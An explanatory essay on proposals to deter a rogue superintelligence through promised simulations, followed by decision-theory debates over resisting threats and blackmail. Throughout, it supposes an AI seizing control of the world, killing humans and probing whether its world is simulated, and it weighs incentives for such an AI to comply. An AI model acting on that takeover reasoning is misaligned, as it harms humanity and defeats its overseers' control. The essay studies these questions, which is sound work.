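# Threat resistance and credibility objections to deterring a superintelligence with promised simulations

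## How promised simulations are meant to restrain a rogue AI

Simulation deterrence is a proposed last line of defence against a rogue AI, meaning an AI with its own goals that can take control of the world from humans. Before anyone builds such an AI, humanity would announce that if it still controls its future after superintelligent machines arrive, it will run simulations of AIs that seize power, and reward or punish each one for how it treats its simulated humans. If humanity loses control, nobody will be left to carry out the plan. But a rogue AI that has just taken over cannot be sure that its victory is real, because a simulated AI would see exactly the same things. It would give up little by sparing people, and if it killed them it might lose whatever the simulators could offer, so it may spare them as a hedge.

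The promise involves two groups of humans in different worlds. The first is the surviving civilization, the people and aligned AIs (AIs that want what humans want of them) who control the future in the worlds where things go well. This group is already safe, but it would have to run the simulations and provide the resources for them. The promise protects the second group, who live in the worlds where things go badly, at the mercy of a rogue AI in base reality (the physical world, as opposed to a simulation run inside it).

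### Nelson's promise

Rolf Nelson proposed the idea in 2007 on SL4, a mailing list about superintelligence. He asked readers to pretend that only two futures are possible. In one, people build a strong friendly AI in 2040 and all is well. In the other, they accidentally unleash a rogue AI that year, and its only goal is to work out some calculation, C, to 400 decimal places. It has read the whole internet and invented self-replicating nanobots, and it is about to turn the Earth into computing hardware for C, which will kill everyone as a side effect. Nelson also stipulated that nothing anyone does before 2040 can change the odds of either future. The problem is what a person in 2007 could still do about the bad one.

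Nelson's answer was to make a loud, public promise. If the good future comes about, around 2050 he will ask the friendly AI to build a copy of the rogue AI from the other future, with the beliefs, goals and observations the original would have had. He will run the copy until it believes it is about to decide whether to destroy mankind. If it goes ahead, he will shut it down and it will never get C. If it relents, rewrites its own code to become friendly and finds a harmless way to calculate C, he will let it finish.

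In the bad future, the rogue AI of 2040 has read Nelson's promise along with everything else on the internet. It cannot tell whether it is the original in 2040 or the copy in 2050, and if it is the copy, attacking humanity is the only sure way never to get C. Nelson's choice of goal helps a good deal, because C is the same wherever a machine computes it. A copy that computes C inside a simulation therefore really gets what it wanted, and the surviving civilization needs very few resources to provide the reward. An AI that wants as many physical paperclips as possible would be harder to reward.

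Nelson then made a second promise, which he considered more powerful. The friendly AI and the rogue AI are both smarter than he is, so he would leave the thinking to them. In 2050 he would ask the friendly AI which of all the concrete promises he could have made in 2007 would have worked best on the rogue AI, and then act as though he had made that one. Nobody in 2007 needs to know what that promise is. The rogue AI only has to predict what the friendly AI would pick, and it may well be clever enough to do that.

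A few months later Nelson generalized this into the Open Promise, on the blog where he also posted *Adam Elga on deterrence* (2007). Its signatories commit to having an AI search, after superintelligence arrives, for the best promise they could have made. They will keep that promise if doing so takes no preparation beforehand, uses no more than about one part in 100,000 of their resources, and obliges nobody to do anything blatantly unethical. The public commitment must also have raised humanity's expected prospects by at least one part in 100,000, for example by lowering the chance of humanity's destruction from 50% to just under 49.9995%. If the AI finds no such promise, the signatories have no obligation. Nelson thought the strategy would probably fail, but that the stakes might make it worth trying anyway.

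Alexey Turchin (2021), in *Message to Any Future AI*, which he published for AIs to find, retold both promises and gave reasons a rogue AI might doubt them. It may not believe that anyone will ever build a friendly AI, that Nelson would have access to one, or that the friendly AI could model the rogue one well enough to copy it. Each of these doubts lowers the AI's estimate of the chance that the copy exists, on which the whole scheme depends.

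### Dr. Evil and self-locating uncertainty

The philosopher Adam Elga had already considered a version with a human villain in *Defeating Dr. Evil with self-locating belief* (2004). Dr. Evil is about to destroy the Earth from an impregnable base on the moon, so the Philosophy Defense Force sends him a letter explaining that it has made a duplicate of him and put the duplicate in a replica of the base. The duplicate's experiences always match Dr. Evil's, so both are now reading the letter. If the duplicate surrenders within ten minutes, the Force will treat him well. Otherwise, it will torture him. Elga asks whether Dr. Evil, who knows that the Force never lies, should surrender.

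Dr. Evil could know every fact about this world, including that there is one original on the moon and one duplicate in a laboratory, and still not know which one he is. Philosophers call this self-locating uncertainty, which means not knowing which of several indistinguishable situations one is in. Elga argues that Dr. Evil should consider himself equally likely to be the original or the duplicate, and should therefore surrender.

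Elga argues for the even split with a thought experiment. While a man named Al sleeps, researchers toss a coin that has a 10% chance of landing heads, and they duplicate him whatever the result. Al and the duplicate wake up in identical states. Al learns nothing about the coin by waking up, so his credence in heads should stay at 10%. It should also stay at 10% if he learns that he is the original. The disputed step is Elga's claim that it should still be 10% if Al learns instead that either the coin landed heads and he is Al, or it landed tails and he is the duplicate. To support this claim, Elga imagines that the researchers let only one of the two wake up, Al on heads and the duplicate on tails. Someone would wake up feeling like Al either way, so whoever wakes has learned nothing about the toss. Only one set of credences fits all three claims: 5% each for heads-and-Al and heads-and-duplicate,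 and 45% each for tails-and-Al and tails-and-duplicate. The chance of being Al is therefore 50%.

One can reply that the disputed step is plausible only to someone who already thinks the original and the duplicate equally likely. Brian Weatherson's *Should We Respond to Evil With Indifference?* (2005) objects to the principle more broadly. It argues that rules assigning equal credence to cases one cannot tell apart usually confuse risk, where the odds are known, with uncertainty, where they are not, and that they lead to incoherent beliefs in some paradoxical situations. These objections do limited damage to deterrence, because the AI only has to think it likely enough that it is a copy, and the odds need not be exactly even. The problem is more serious if the AI refuses to assign any probability to being a copy, because it then has nothing to multiply the reward by.

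A bigger difference between Elga's case and Nelson's is that Dr. Evil and his duplicate live in the same world, whereas Nelson's original AI exists only if humans fail and its copy exists only if they succeed. Elga restricts his indifference principle to predicaments within one world. He calls it absurd to extend it to all indistinguishable predicaments, since one would then have to take the possibility of being a brain in a vat as seriously as ordinary life. So the AI cannot get its credence from an indifference principle alone, but also needs a view on how likely humans were to succeed.

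Elga was uneasy with his conclusion. Dr. Evil could have protected himself in advance by filling his base with hundreds of brains in vats, each in the same state of mind as him and each to be tortured if it surrendered. The Force could respond with thousands of its own, and he with millions. Elga did not like the thought that the fate of the Earth might depend on such a "brain race". When Nelson came across the paper in December 2007, he guessed in *Adam Elga on deterrence* that Elga would not surrender if someone really put the question to him. Nelson wrote elsewhere on the same blog that neither he nor his readers would ever act on this kind of reasoning, and that what mattered was whether an AI might.

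### How sure the AI has to be

Nelson worked out an example using a version of AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of an ideal reward-seeking agent, that runs on finite computing power. Alice and Bob both offer to build a friendly AI. Alice would succeed and Bob would build AIXI by mistake, but nobody can tell in advance which of them would fail. A coin toss decides who builds. Before the toss, Alice announces that if she wins, her friendly AI will create an AIXI and feed it exactly what it would have observed if Bob had won. AIXI therefore exists whoever wins, receives the same inputs, and has to act the same way in both cases.

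In the draft posted alongside *Adam Elga on deterrence*, Nelson gave AIXI a payoff of 1 if it defects in base reality, taking over without regard for anyone. If it tries the same thing in the simulation, Alice's friendly AI shuts it off and it gets 0. If it complies, taking control but leaving people reasonable freedom wherever it safely can, it gets 0.999 in either case. If q is AIXI's credence that it is in the simulation, defecting has an expected payoff of 1 − q and complying has a payoff of 0.999, so complying is better whenever q is above 0.001.

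AIXI weights a hypothesis by the length of the shortest program that would produce AIXI's observations, and each extra bit halves the weight. If it used the coin's odds instead, its credence would be one half, five hundred times what Nelson needs. The two hypotheses here are nearly the same program. They differ mainly in how they pick out AIXI's place in the world, say as the first powerful AI ever to exist or as the second. The simulation hypothesis can be about ten bits longer before its weight relative to the other drops below one in a thousand. Nelson also noticed that this version of AIXI assigns zero reward forever to any scenario it cannot compute, so AIXI will disregard the simulation unless Alice's AI stays simple enough for AIXI to predict.

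The calculation is sound, but the 0.999 comes from Nelson's assumption that, to tolerate humans, the AI would give up a thousandth of what it could have. If it would give up more, the threshold is higher.

In his book *Superintelligence* (2014), Nick Bostrom later named the broader phenomenon "anthropic capture", in which an AI suspects that it may be living in a simulation and so behaves in whatever way it thinks the simulators would reward. No promise is needed. Bostrom reasoned that a young superintelligence still uses only a small part of one planet's resources, so an advanced civilization could simulate great numbers of them with a minute fraction of its computers. A young superintelligence should therefore take seriously the possibility that it is simulated. How it responds depends on its goals, and Bostrom distinguished two kinds of AI. An AI with satiable values, which a limited amount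 of resources almost fully satisfies, can get nearly everything it wants inside a simulation, so it has strong reason to please the simulators. An AI with what may be called linear values, for which each additional unit of resources is worth as much as the last, might behave as if it were certainly in base reality even while thinking that it probably was not, because only in base reality could it turn galaxies into paperclips.

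*A testable framework for AI alignment* (2026) proposes trying to produce the suspicion directly in the AI. It sets out a "Simulation Theology", a worldview for AI systems based on the simulation hypothesis, and protocols for testing whether this worldview makes them less deceptive where training on human feedback falls short. Nelson instead wanted somebody to build the simulations, so that an AI reasoning correctly would have grounds to worry.

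### Ten planets for one

In a 2024 post on the forum LessWrong, David Matolcsi proposed a version meant to influence even the linear AIs. He assumes that a surviving civilization conquers a large part of the universe and uses a small fraction of it to simulate societies on the verge of building advanced AI. The simulations are good enough that an AI just able to take over its world cannot be sure whether it is in one. Whether anyone could build such simulations is a separate question, since the argument requires only that the AI cannot rule them out. The civilization then waits for an AI to take over inside a simulation and observes what it does.

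To earn the reward, the AI has to stabilize its world, keep anyone from building another dangerous AI and otherwise leave the humans unharmed. It then has to alter its own code so that it and its successors will let people live freely on Earth for at least a billion years. An AI that does this receives ten planets in base reality, to use as it likes as long as it does not torture anyone. If an AI harms the humans, or starts testing whether its world is simulated before it has altered its code, the simulators stop it and give it at most a server to run on.

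As a rogue AI in base reality takes over more of the universe, it will become confident that nobody would bother to simulate all this, and it will then have no reason left to be nice. Matolcsi therefore wants the AI to commit early, while it is still unsure whether it is in a simulation, to leaving Earth alone. It can still conquer everything else later.

He also gave rough figures for what he personally would offer. He would give an AI ten planets for leaving people alone, reduced in proportion to how many it kills while taking power. He would still give two if some humans survive permanently and in freedom, or if the AI kills everyone physically but keeps them running as uploads, provided the uploads are conscious in about the way people are. Improvements to Earth could earn another ten. He thought a surviving civilization could ask for much more from AIs that care only about their own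 survival or about some bounded task. Such an AI would be certain to survive if it handed power to a successor aligned with humanity. Its chance of survival would be 50% if it only spared the Earth, and at most 25% if it refused to cooperate at all.

Let q again be the paperclip maximizer's credence that it is in a simulation, and assume the server is worth nothing to it. By complying, it gains ten planets if it is simulated and gives up one, the Earth, if it is in base reality. Complying is therefore the better choice when 10q is greater than 1 − q, or when q is greater than 1/11, about 9%. This threshold is about ninety times Nelson's, but this AI is much harder to satisfy. Bostrom's linear AI ignored the simulation hypothesis because it could gain so little in a simulation. Matolcsi offers real planets outside the simulation, so the AI has more to gain if it is simulated than it has to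 lose by giving up the Earth.

### The general condition

Both examples take the AI's credence as given. To see where it comes from, let p be the chance that humans succeed in keeping control, and let f be the follow-through probability, the chance that a surviving civilization really runs and pays for the promised simulations. N is the number of simulations it runs, R the reward per copy and c what complying costs an AI in base reality. Assume that each failure produces one rogue AI. Then the expected number of simulated AIs in this position is p·f·N, and the expected number of real ones is 1 − p. An AI that weights its possible situations by these expected numbers has a credence of

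q = p·f·N / (p·f·N + 1 − p)

that it is simulated. It gains R if it is, and loses c if it is not, so it should comply when q·R is greater than (1 − q)·c. The denominators cancel, and what remains is

p·f·N·R > (1 − p)·c.

In Matolcsi's case, R = 10 and c = 1. Nelson's case also fits, where c = 0.001 is what a real AI gives up and R = 0.999 is what a simulated AI saves.

Both p and f can be quite low. Suppose that humans have a one in ten chance of succeeding, that their descendants have a one in a hundred chance of keeping the promise, and that the AI gives up one planet by sparing Earth. Then N·R has to exceed 0.9 / 0.001, or 900 planets. At ten planets per copy, that takes a little over ninety simulations. Matolcsi emphasizes that if the surviving civilization concludes its success was a fluke, it can run more simulations or offer a larger reward for each.

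Nobody in the surviving civilization knows which rogue AI would have killed them, but in principle they do not need to. If AIs of some type make up one in a thousand of the failures, and the simulators draw their copies at random from the same distribution, then that type also makes up one in a thousand of the copies. Both sides of the condition shrink by the same factor. The simulators do need a decent estimate of the distribution, which is hard to get.

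How the AI reaches this condition depends on its decision theory, its rule for getting from beliefs and goals to a choice. Under causal decision theory (CDT), an agent chooses the act with the best expected effects, given what it now knows. A CDT agent complies because it might be the copy, in which case complying would bring about the reward. Once it is sure it is in base reality, it no longer has a reason to comply, which is why Matolcsi wants the commitment so early.

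Under updateless decision theory (UDT), an agent chooses the policy that would have looked best before it learned its situation. It evaluates the policy "spare the humans" across all the worlds at once, without needing to ask which copy it is. Under that policy, the agent gains N·R from a surviving civilization with probability p·f and loses c with probability 1 − p, which gives the same inequality. However, a UDT agent may follow the policy even when it knows it is in base reality, because the policy benefits it in worlds where humans won. Philosophers and AI theorists call this acausal trade, an exchange in which the parties cannot communicate or affect one another and each acts on a prediction of what the other does.

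For an AI that values total resources, N and R matter only through their product, the total payment s = N·R. Ninety copies with ten planets each are worth the same to it as one copy with 900. The single copy does have an advantage, because the condition above relies on weighting by the number of copies, which a CDT agent might not accept. It could first divide its credence between the worlds where humans succeed and those where they fail, and only then among the copies in each. N then drops out of its credence, and it complies only if p·f·R is greater than (1 − p)·c. Each copy in the example would need more than 900 planets, so ninety copies would need more than 81,000 in total. With a single copy, the two ways of counting agree.

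A satiable AI that cares only about its own fate is the opposite case. It has little use for a second planet, so raising R soon achieves nothing. Running more simulated copies can still raise its credence that it is one of them, if it bases that credence on the number of copies, and each copy may cost the simulators little more than the server it runs on.

The scheme can fail at several points, and Nelson was still revising his own list of them in *Things that could go wrong (version 2)* (2012). The inequality assumes an AI that takes the promised consequences at face value and weighs them, but an AI might refuse, as a matter of policy, to respond to this kind of pressure. Such a refusal matters most where the promise amounts to a threat, meaning a conditional plan to harm someone, at some loss to oneself, in order to change what they do. Nelson's plug looks more like a threat than Matolcsi's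 planets do. The term f depends on people who are already safe and have other uses for their planets. The inequality also leaves out other simulators, who may want different things from the AI, and any simulations the AI runs itself. The total reward has to exceed (1 − p)·c / (p·f), which grows quickly as p or f gets small, and c may be much more than one planet if sparing people slows the AI down. Even an AI that complies in full keeps everything except c, which in Matolcsi's version means that humanity gets the Earth and the AI gets the rest of the reachable universe.

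## Why an agent might do better by ignoring threats

An agent can decide in advance never to give in to threats, even when giving in would do it less harm than refusing. Such a threat-resistant policy is meant to make threats less common. If threateners can tell beforehand who would give in, they will target only those agents. Agents that refuse may then do better overall, even though refusing an actual threat would harm them badly. Economists and philosophers debated this idea long before anyone applied it to AI, mostly in cases involving robbers, blackmailers and nuclear powers.

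### Mechanical blackmail

In *Functional Decision Theory* (2017), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares describe a case called mechanical blackmail, taken from Soares and Fallenstein's *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (2015). (Soares later used functional decision theory against promised simulations.) A blackmailer has information that would incriminate both her and her victim. She has written a program that will publish it unless he wires her $1,000 within 24 hours. Publication would cost each of them $1,000,000, and she cannot stop the program once it is running. Because she does not want to incriminate herself, she first predicts whether he would pay, and her predictions are always right. She does nothing if he would refuse, but if he would pay, she runs the program, which sends him a letter.

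Suppose a victim who follows CDT has just opened the letter. The blackmailer has already started the program, and nothing he does now can change that. He can pay $1,000 or lose $1,000,000, so he pays. The blackmailer foresaw this, which is why she ran the program. If, before she made her prediction, someone had offered him a way to bind himself to refuse, he would have taken it, and even paid for it. But the fact that he would have bound himself then gives a CDT agent no reason to refuse once the letter has arrived.

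A UDT agent asks which policy would have looked best before the letter came. The blackmailer predicts the agent's policy, so the agent loses $1,000 if its policy is to pay, but she sends no letter if its policy is to refuse. The agent would therefore refuse even if it had received the letter. Functional decision theory (FDT), the version that Yudkowsky and Soares defend, leads to the same choice through slightly different reasoning. An FDT agent thinks of its decision as the output of a mathematical function and assumes that the blackmailer's prediction depends on the same function, so when it imagines refusing, it also imagines that she predicted a refusal.

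Neither theory makes an agent stubborn in general. In another of the paper's examples, based on one by the philosopher Derek Parfit, an agent is dying in the desert. A driver will take her to the city only if she will then withdraw $1,000 and hand it over. The driver cannot enforce the deal but detects lies with 99% accuracy. Once safe in the city, a CDT agent would have no reason to pay. She knows this, so she cannot honestly promise to pay, and the driver leaves her to die. An FDT agent pays and lives. It refuses the blackmailer and pays the driver because, in both cases, people who can predict its behavior will treat it better if it does.

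### When refusing is the better policy

The perfect predictor does much of the work here. Let a be the chance that an agent whose policy is to pay receives the threat, and b the chance that an agent whose policy is to refuse receives it anyway. Paying then costs a × $1,000 on average and refusing costs b × $1,000,000, so refusing is the better policy only when

b/a < 0.001.

For other sums, the threshold is the demand divided by the damage. The smaller the demand relative to the damage, the better the threatener has to be at avoiding refusers for refusal to make sense.

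Yudkowsky and Soares consider a case in which payers always receive the blackmailer's letter and refusers receive it 0.09% of the time. A refuser loses $900 on average and a payer loses $1,000, so an FDT agent refuses, even after receiving a letter sent by mistake. Yudkowsky and Soares add that the agent would pay if the error rate were 0.011%, but this must be a slip for 0.11%, since at 0.011% a refuser would lose only $110 on average.

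An accuracy of 99% is not nearly enough. The table gives the average losses if the blackmailer is equally good at recognizing payers and refusers.

| Accuracy | Payer's average loss | Refuser's average loss |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | $900 | $100,000 |
| 99% | $990 | $10,000 |
| 99.9% | $999 | $1,000 |
| 99.99% | $999.90 | $100 |

A UDT agent should pay in a single encounter with a 99% accurate blackmailer. UDT leads an agent to resist threats only if threateners rarely threaten agents that refuse.

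In the example, a refusal costs the blackmailer $1,000,000 and a payment earns her only $1,000, so she should run the program only if she thinks payment is at least a thousand times as likely as refusal. When a 99% accurate test identifies someone as a payer, it multiplies the odds of payment by 99. The odds before the test must therefore be about ten to one, which means about 91% of her potential victims must be payers. If more than about 9% of people refused, she would do better to give up blackmail. Refusers therefore help everyone else, but as long as they are rare, they bear the loss themselves. A threatener who loses nothing when a victim refuses can threaten everyone, which makes b equal to a, and then refusing only brings a loss.

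The best policy also depends on which other blackmailers the agent expects to meet. Suppose it will face one 99% accurate blackmailer and several perfect ones, and cannot tell them apart. Refusing costs it $9,010 more than paying with the first, but $1,000 less with each of the others, so refusing is the better policy if there are at least ten perfect ones. If it can tell them apart, it might pay the inaccurate blackmailer and refuse the rest. But that gives blackmailers a reason to predict inaccurately, or not to predict, and to make this known. If both sides reason this way, they may race to commit first.

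### Schelling, Gauthier and Parfit

The economist Thomas Schelling pointed out in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) that weakness can be an advantage against threats. A threat works only if the victim hears it, understands it and can comply. People may therefore gain by cutting off communication or by giving someone else control of their money. Being irrational can even help. Parfit illustrated this in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) with a robber who threatens to shoot a man's children unless he opens his safe. The man takes a drug that makes him thoroughly irrational for a while. The robber sees that threats no longer affect the man, and so has less reason to carry them out.

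Schelling's victims escape threats by losing the ability to comply or to think clearly, whereas a UDT agent could still comply but chooses not to. The philosopher David Gauthier defended choices of this kind in "Deterrence, Maximization, and Rationality" (1984) and *Morals by Agreement* (1986). He argued that if it is rational to adopt a disposition, it is also rational to act on it, even when the act itself leaves the agent worse off.

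Parfit replied in "Bombs and Coconuts" (2001). Two people share a desert island, and each can see what the other is disposed to do. One has become a threat-fulfiller, who always carries out his threats, and he plans to enslave the other by threatening to blow them both up. The other protects himself by becoming a threat-ignorer, which is rational because threatening him is now pointless. But the threat-fulfiller, by mistake or in a brief lapse, still threatens to blow them both up unless he gets a coconut. On Gauthier's view, it would be rational to keep the coconut and die. Parfit thought it was plainly irrational to ignore this threat, even though it had been rational to become a threat-ignorer.

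Gauthier had by then narrowed his claim. In "Assure and Threaten" (1994) he held that carrying out a plan is rational only if one can still expect to do better than if one had never adopted it. By this test it is rational to repay someone who has already helped, but not to carry out a threat that has failed. The test also seems to let the threat-ignorer hand over the coconut. Philosophers have not settled the matter. In *Commitment and Resoluteness in Rational Choice*, Chrisoula Andreou surveys arguments that a rational agent can stick to a plan against its present preferences. Some proponents first identify the most beneficial way of deliberating and then defend whatever acts it leads to, much as defenders of UDT do.

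### The case against functional decision theory

Wolfgang Schwarz, who had refereed *Functional Decision Theory* for a philosophy journal, published his criticisms in *On Functional Decision Theory* (2018). His main objection is much like Parfit's. Suppose that an indiscretion would ruin someone if it came out, and that he can keep it quiet by paying a blackmailer $1, once. The blackmailer is an extremely good but fallible predictor. The victim is certain that he will never be in a similar situation again, so refusing would not discourage future blackmailers. Schwarz thinks the victim would be insane not to pay. If the victim were known to refuse, he probably would not have been threatened, but "[n]ot being blackmailed isn't on the table" now that he has been.

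If ruin costs $1,000,000 and the blackmailer demands $1, the threshold for b/a falls to one in a million. A UDT agent would therefore pay most such blackmailers and refuse only the very best predictors. Schwarz's objection applies to those refusals, and he admits that neither side can prove its judgement from neutral premises.

In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019), the philosopher William MacAskill gives a more extreme example. The last person in the universe must choose between two open boxes. Taking the right-hand box costs $100. The left-hand box is free but contains a bomb that would burn him to death. A long-dead predictor put the bomb there because she predicted that he would take the right-hand box, and she left a note telling him so. If she had predicted the left-hand box, she would have left it empty. She makes one mistake in a trillion trillion predictions. According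 to MacAskill, FDT recommends taking the left-hand box and burning to death, because an agent with that policy almost always finds the box empty and saves $100. MacAskill thinks any plausible decision theory must satisfy a principle he calls Guaranteed Payoffs, under which someone who knows for certain what each option will bring should choose the best one.

Abram Demski, who works on theories of this kind, replied in a comment on MacAskill's essay that UDT is optimal in the sense that it selects the policy with the highest expected value by the agent's prior, the probabilities it had before observing anything. He argued that anyone who poses a decision problem should also be able to say how agents come to face it, and that we should judge a policy by its results across that whole process. By this standard, a person who would take the left-hand box has a one in a trillion trillion chance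 of burning to death, while one who would take the right-hand box pays $100 almost every time. The first policy is better unless burning to death is worse than losing 10^26 dollars. Another comment noted that MacAskill does not specify what the predictor's simulation of the man sees. If it sees an empty left-hand box, it will take that box whatever the man would do about a bomb. In that case, he can infer that the predictor made a mistake, and UDT also recommends paying the $100.

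*Pragmatic FDT and predictors as game theory* (2026) replaces the bomb with a more familiar case, in which a criminal can encrypt a company's data and demand $100 for its return. A refusal would also hurt him, through wasted effort and police attention, so he attacks only companies that he expects to pay. He almost never attacks a company that refuses on principle, but once in a trillion trillion times he does, and it loses its data. On this view, Schwarz and MacAskill judge the rare unlucky case while the defenders judge the policy, and the meaning of "rational" does not settle who is right.

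A LessWrong user called dxu gave Schwarz a different reply, arguing that the person holding the letter cannot assume he is real. He might be the hypothetical person whose response the blackmailer is considering, and then his decision determines whether the real person ever gets a letter. In the discussion below his post, Schwarz answered that he was sure he was the real version of himself, and that nothing he could do would make him merely hypothetical. The blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2026), in *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong*, adds that a self-interested simulation would have no reason to care what happened to the original.

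Yudkowsky and Soares rest much of their case on the claim that FDT agents end up with more of what they want. Schwarz objects that this depends on whom one counts. Among people who have already received a blackmail letter, those who follow CDT lose less. Across whole lifetimes, selfish FDT agents may well do better, because they receive fewer letters. The result also depends on the agent's environment, since FDT agents would do badly if somebody punished people for using FDT. Yudkowsky and Soares exclude such cases and compare theories only on "fair" problems, in which the outcome depends on what the agent does and not on how it decides, but they concede that they cannot define fairness precisely. *Why Prefer Any Decision Theory?* (2026) defends the exclusion by symmetry. For every imaginary tyrant who rewards CDT and punishes FDT, one can imagine another who does the reverse, so the two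 cancel out and only the fair problems matter when choosing a theory. This works only if the agent considers both tyrants equally likely, and an agent facing real threateners may have evidence that they are not.

Schwarz also describes a case without a tyrant in which FDT agents seem to do worse. A man is deciding whether to have children. He knows having them would make him miserable, but he thinks his father faced the same choice and used FDT. If FDT recommended not having children, he would probably not exist, and he would rather be miserable than not exist. So he has children and is miserable. One reader objected that if every generation reasoned like this, the chain of ancestors could never have started. Schwarz answered that the case involves no contradiction because the man is only fairly confident about his father. Schwarz also said he could not see how FDT agents do better in this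 case, even statistically.

He argues that a CDT agent can also get the benefits of refusing if it has enough pride that it would rather bring the blackmailer down with it than submit. In mechanical blackmail, the satisfaction of refusing would have to be worth more than $999,000 to the agent. If blackmailers know about its pride, they leave it alone just as they would an FDT agent. Resistance to threats can therefore come from an agent's values as well as its decision theory, so learning that an AI follows CDT does not show that it will give in.

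MacAskill prefers to evaluate acts separately from characters and rules, and CDT can be used for both. It may then turn out that the best kind of person to be is one who refuses blackmail, but that refusing is the wrong act once the blackmail letter arrives. Bentham's Bulldog draws the same distinction and says that decision theory is about which acts are rational, not how to program an AI. *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as "commitment theory"* (2026) largely accepts this. It suggests that defenders of FDT stop calling the refusal rational and describe it as loyalty to a commitment that it was rational to make. On this view, an agent should commit now, in general terms, to doing whatever it would have been good to have committed to earlier.

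This dispute matters less than it seems to for predicting what an agent will do. Both sides agree that if threateners predict well enough, an agent would want to be the kind that refuses, and an agent that can rewrite itself can become that kind. Yudkowsky and Soares say that a CDT agent with this ability would stop using CDT for future dilemmas but keep using it for those already under way. It would then refuse a blackmailer who examined it after the rewrite, but still pay one who based their prediction on what it was like before.

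### What the theory leaves undefined

To estimate the rates a and b, the agent needs to know how often it would receive threats if its own policy were different, which measured frequencies may not reveal. MacAskill notes that a predictor may rely on something as crude as whether a person is English or Scottish. Suppose the English usually pay, so a blackmailer writes only to them. She will rarely write to a refuser, so refusing appears to work. But an English refuser gets as many letters as any other English person, so for him b equals a and he gains nothing by refusing.

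To tell these cases apart, an FDT agent relies on logical counterfactuals, which are claims about what would be true if a mathematical fact were different. If the agent's algorithm outputs "refuse" when given a certain letter, it does so as necessarily as 6,288 and 1,048 add to 7,336. To ask what the blackmailer would have predicted if the output had been "pay" is therefore to suppose something impossible. Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge that nobody has a satisfactory account of how to reason from such a supposition, and they call this the main drawback of FDT compared with CDT. Schwarz points out that in ordinary mathematics everything follows from a contradiction, so the agent could conclude both that the letter would come and that it would not. He adds that the agent's resulting probabilities may not even be coherent. Yudkowsky and Soares respond that mathematicians reason comfortably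 about unproved conjectures that may turn out to be contradictory, and that people are fairly good at noticing when others are predicting them.

The agent also has to know which processes in the world are running its algorithm. MacAskill imagines a foreign calculator that shows a minus sign wherever an ordinary one shows none, and vice versa. Whether the two run the same algorithm depends on what the minus sign means to the people who use it, and he doubts that any further fact settles the question. *Pragmatic FDT* tries to avoid relying on such a fact. Its agent starts with the choice that CDT recommends. It then looks for processes that demonstrably match its own decision-making, such as a simulation of it, and departs from CDT only if it would gain even after allowing for the chance that the match is false. This avoids the metaphysical question, but an agent that finds no match follows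 CDT and will give in to the blackmailer.

Others have tried to make the theory precise. *Cheating Death in Damascus* (Levinstein and Soares, 2020) presented FDT in the *Journal of Philosophy*. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (2023) expresses CDT, FDT and a third theory in one kind of causal diagram, which makes them easier to compare. In *Decisions are for making bad outcomes inconsistent* (2017), a post from MIRI, where Yudkowsky and Soares worked, a correspondent proposed that FDT is less a rival to standard theory than a way of writing down games that contain very good predictors. On this view, ordinary game theory should give the right answer once someone has specified such a game properly.

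Demski argues that UDT needs no logical counterfactuals as long as there is only one player and the rest of the world responds to it in a fixed way, but he says this does not cover games with several players. Blackmail is such a game, yet the calculation with a and b assumes that the blackmailer responds in a fixed way. If she chooses her policy as carefully as the victim chooses his, she might threaten everyone, whatever she predicts, hoping that her victims will foresee this and adopt a policy of paying. UDT does not determine which of them should yield.

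There is also no formal definition that separates threats from other conditional acts. The usual informal definition, a plan to harm someone at a loss to oneself in order to influence them, is too broad. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to divide $10, and the other either accepts or leaves both with nothing. A responder who rejects any offer below $4 fits the definition, since she gives up money to deprive the proposer of more, but most people would say she is standing up to a greedy proposer rather than threatening him. A state that spends money on imprisoning thieves to deter theft also fits the definition.

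One could try to repair the definition by measuring harm against a default, which is what the other party would have done with no hope of influencing the victim. The blackmailer would have kept quiet, so saying he will publish is a threat. The driver in the desert would have driven on, so her lift is an offer. But the default is often unclear. A proposer might say that a responder with no hope of influencing him would accept any offer above zero. The responder might say that the default is an even split and that the proposer is departing from it. Each can sincerely believe that the other is making the threat. An agent that refuses to give in to any threat therefore also needs a view about what everyone is entitled to.

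### Bargaining without rewarding threats

Many theories of bargaining reward threats. In John Nash's solution, two parties choose the agreement that maximizes the product of their gains over a disagreement point, which is what each gets if the talks fail. A party that can make failure worse for the other side therefore gets a better share. The CoCo value, a related solution for players who can pay each other, rewards threats explicitly. Each player gets half of the largest total they could earn together, plus or minus half of the advantage one would have if each tried only to come out ahead of the other.

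Suppose Alice and Bob can earn $100 together and nothing apart. The CoCo value gives them $50 each. Now Alice builds a device that can cost Bob $60 and costs her $10 to use. Using it would leave her $50 better off than him, so her share rises to $75 and his falls to $25, even though she never uses it. If the device could cost him $120, she would get $105 and he would have to pay her $5 not to use it. *Less Threat-Dependent Bargaining Solutions?? (3/2)* looked for alternatives that don't reward such threats, and the same series of posts proposed one in 2022, the ROSE value. Its central result is that threats of plain destruction have no effect, because giving players buttons that destroy any fixed amount of each other's payoffs doesn't change anyone's ROSE value.

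The ROSE value is only a partial solution. The proof that no other solution has the desired properties covers only a simple case, in which one player can act freely and the other can only pay. Some games have several ROSE outcomes, so the players still have to bargain over which one to choose. The ROSE value also fails against certain conditional threats. A replacement described later provably handles these threats but still needed a good deal of work. There was also no argument that agents would arrive at such a solution from simpler principles of choice.

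An agent that ignores threats can also mistake ordinary trade for extortion. One reader considered a baker who has already baked a loaf and can either sell it or throw it away. Throwing it away gains him nothing, so a customer who ignores threats will offer him a cent. The ingredients cost a dollar, so he will soon be out of business. To avoid this, he has to agree on a price before he bakes, when he can still decline without bluffing.

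The economists Ray and Vohra (2024) also try to limit what threats can achieve, in bargaining where groups of players can threaten the rest. In their solution, a group's threat sets a minimum that the agreement has to satisfy, whereas in Nash's solution it shifts the point from which everyone measures their gains. If the agreement already satisfies that minimum, the threat changes nothing. However, their groups' threats are based on what the members could agree among themselves, not on building a device to hurt the others.

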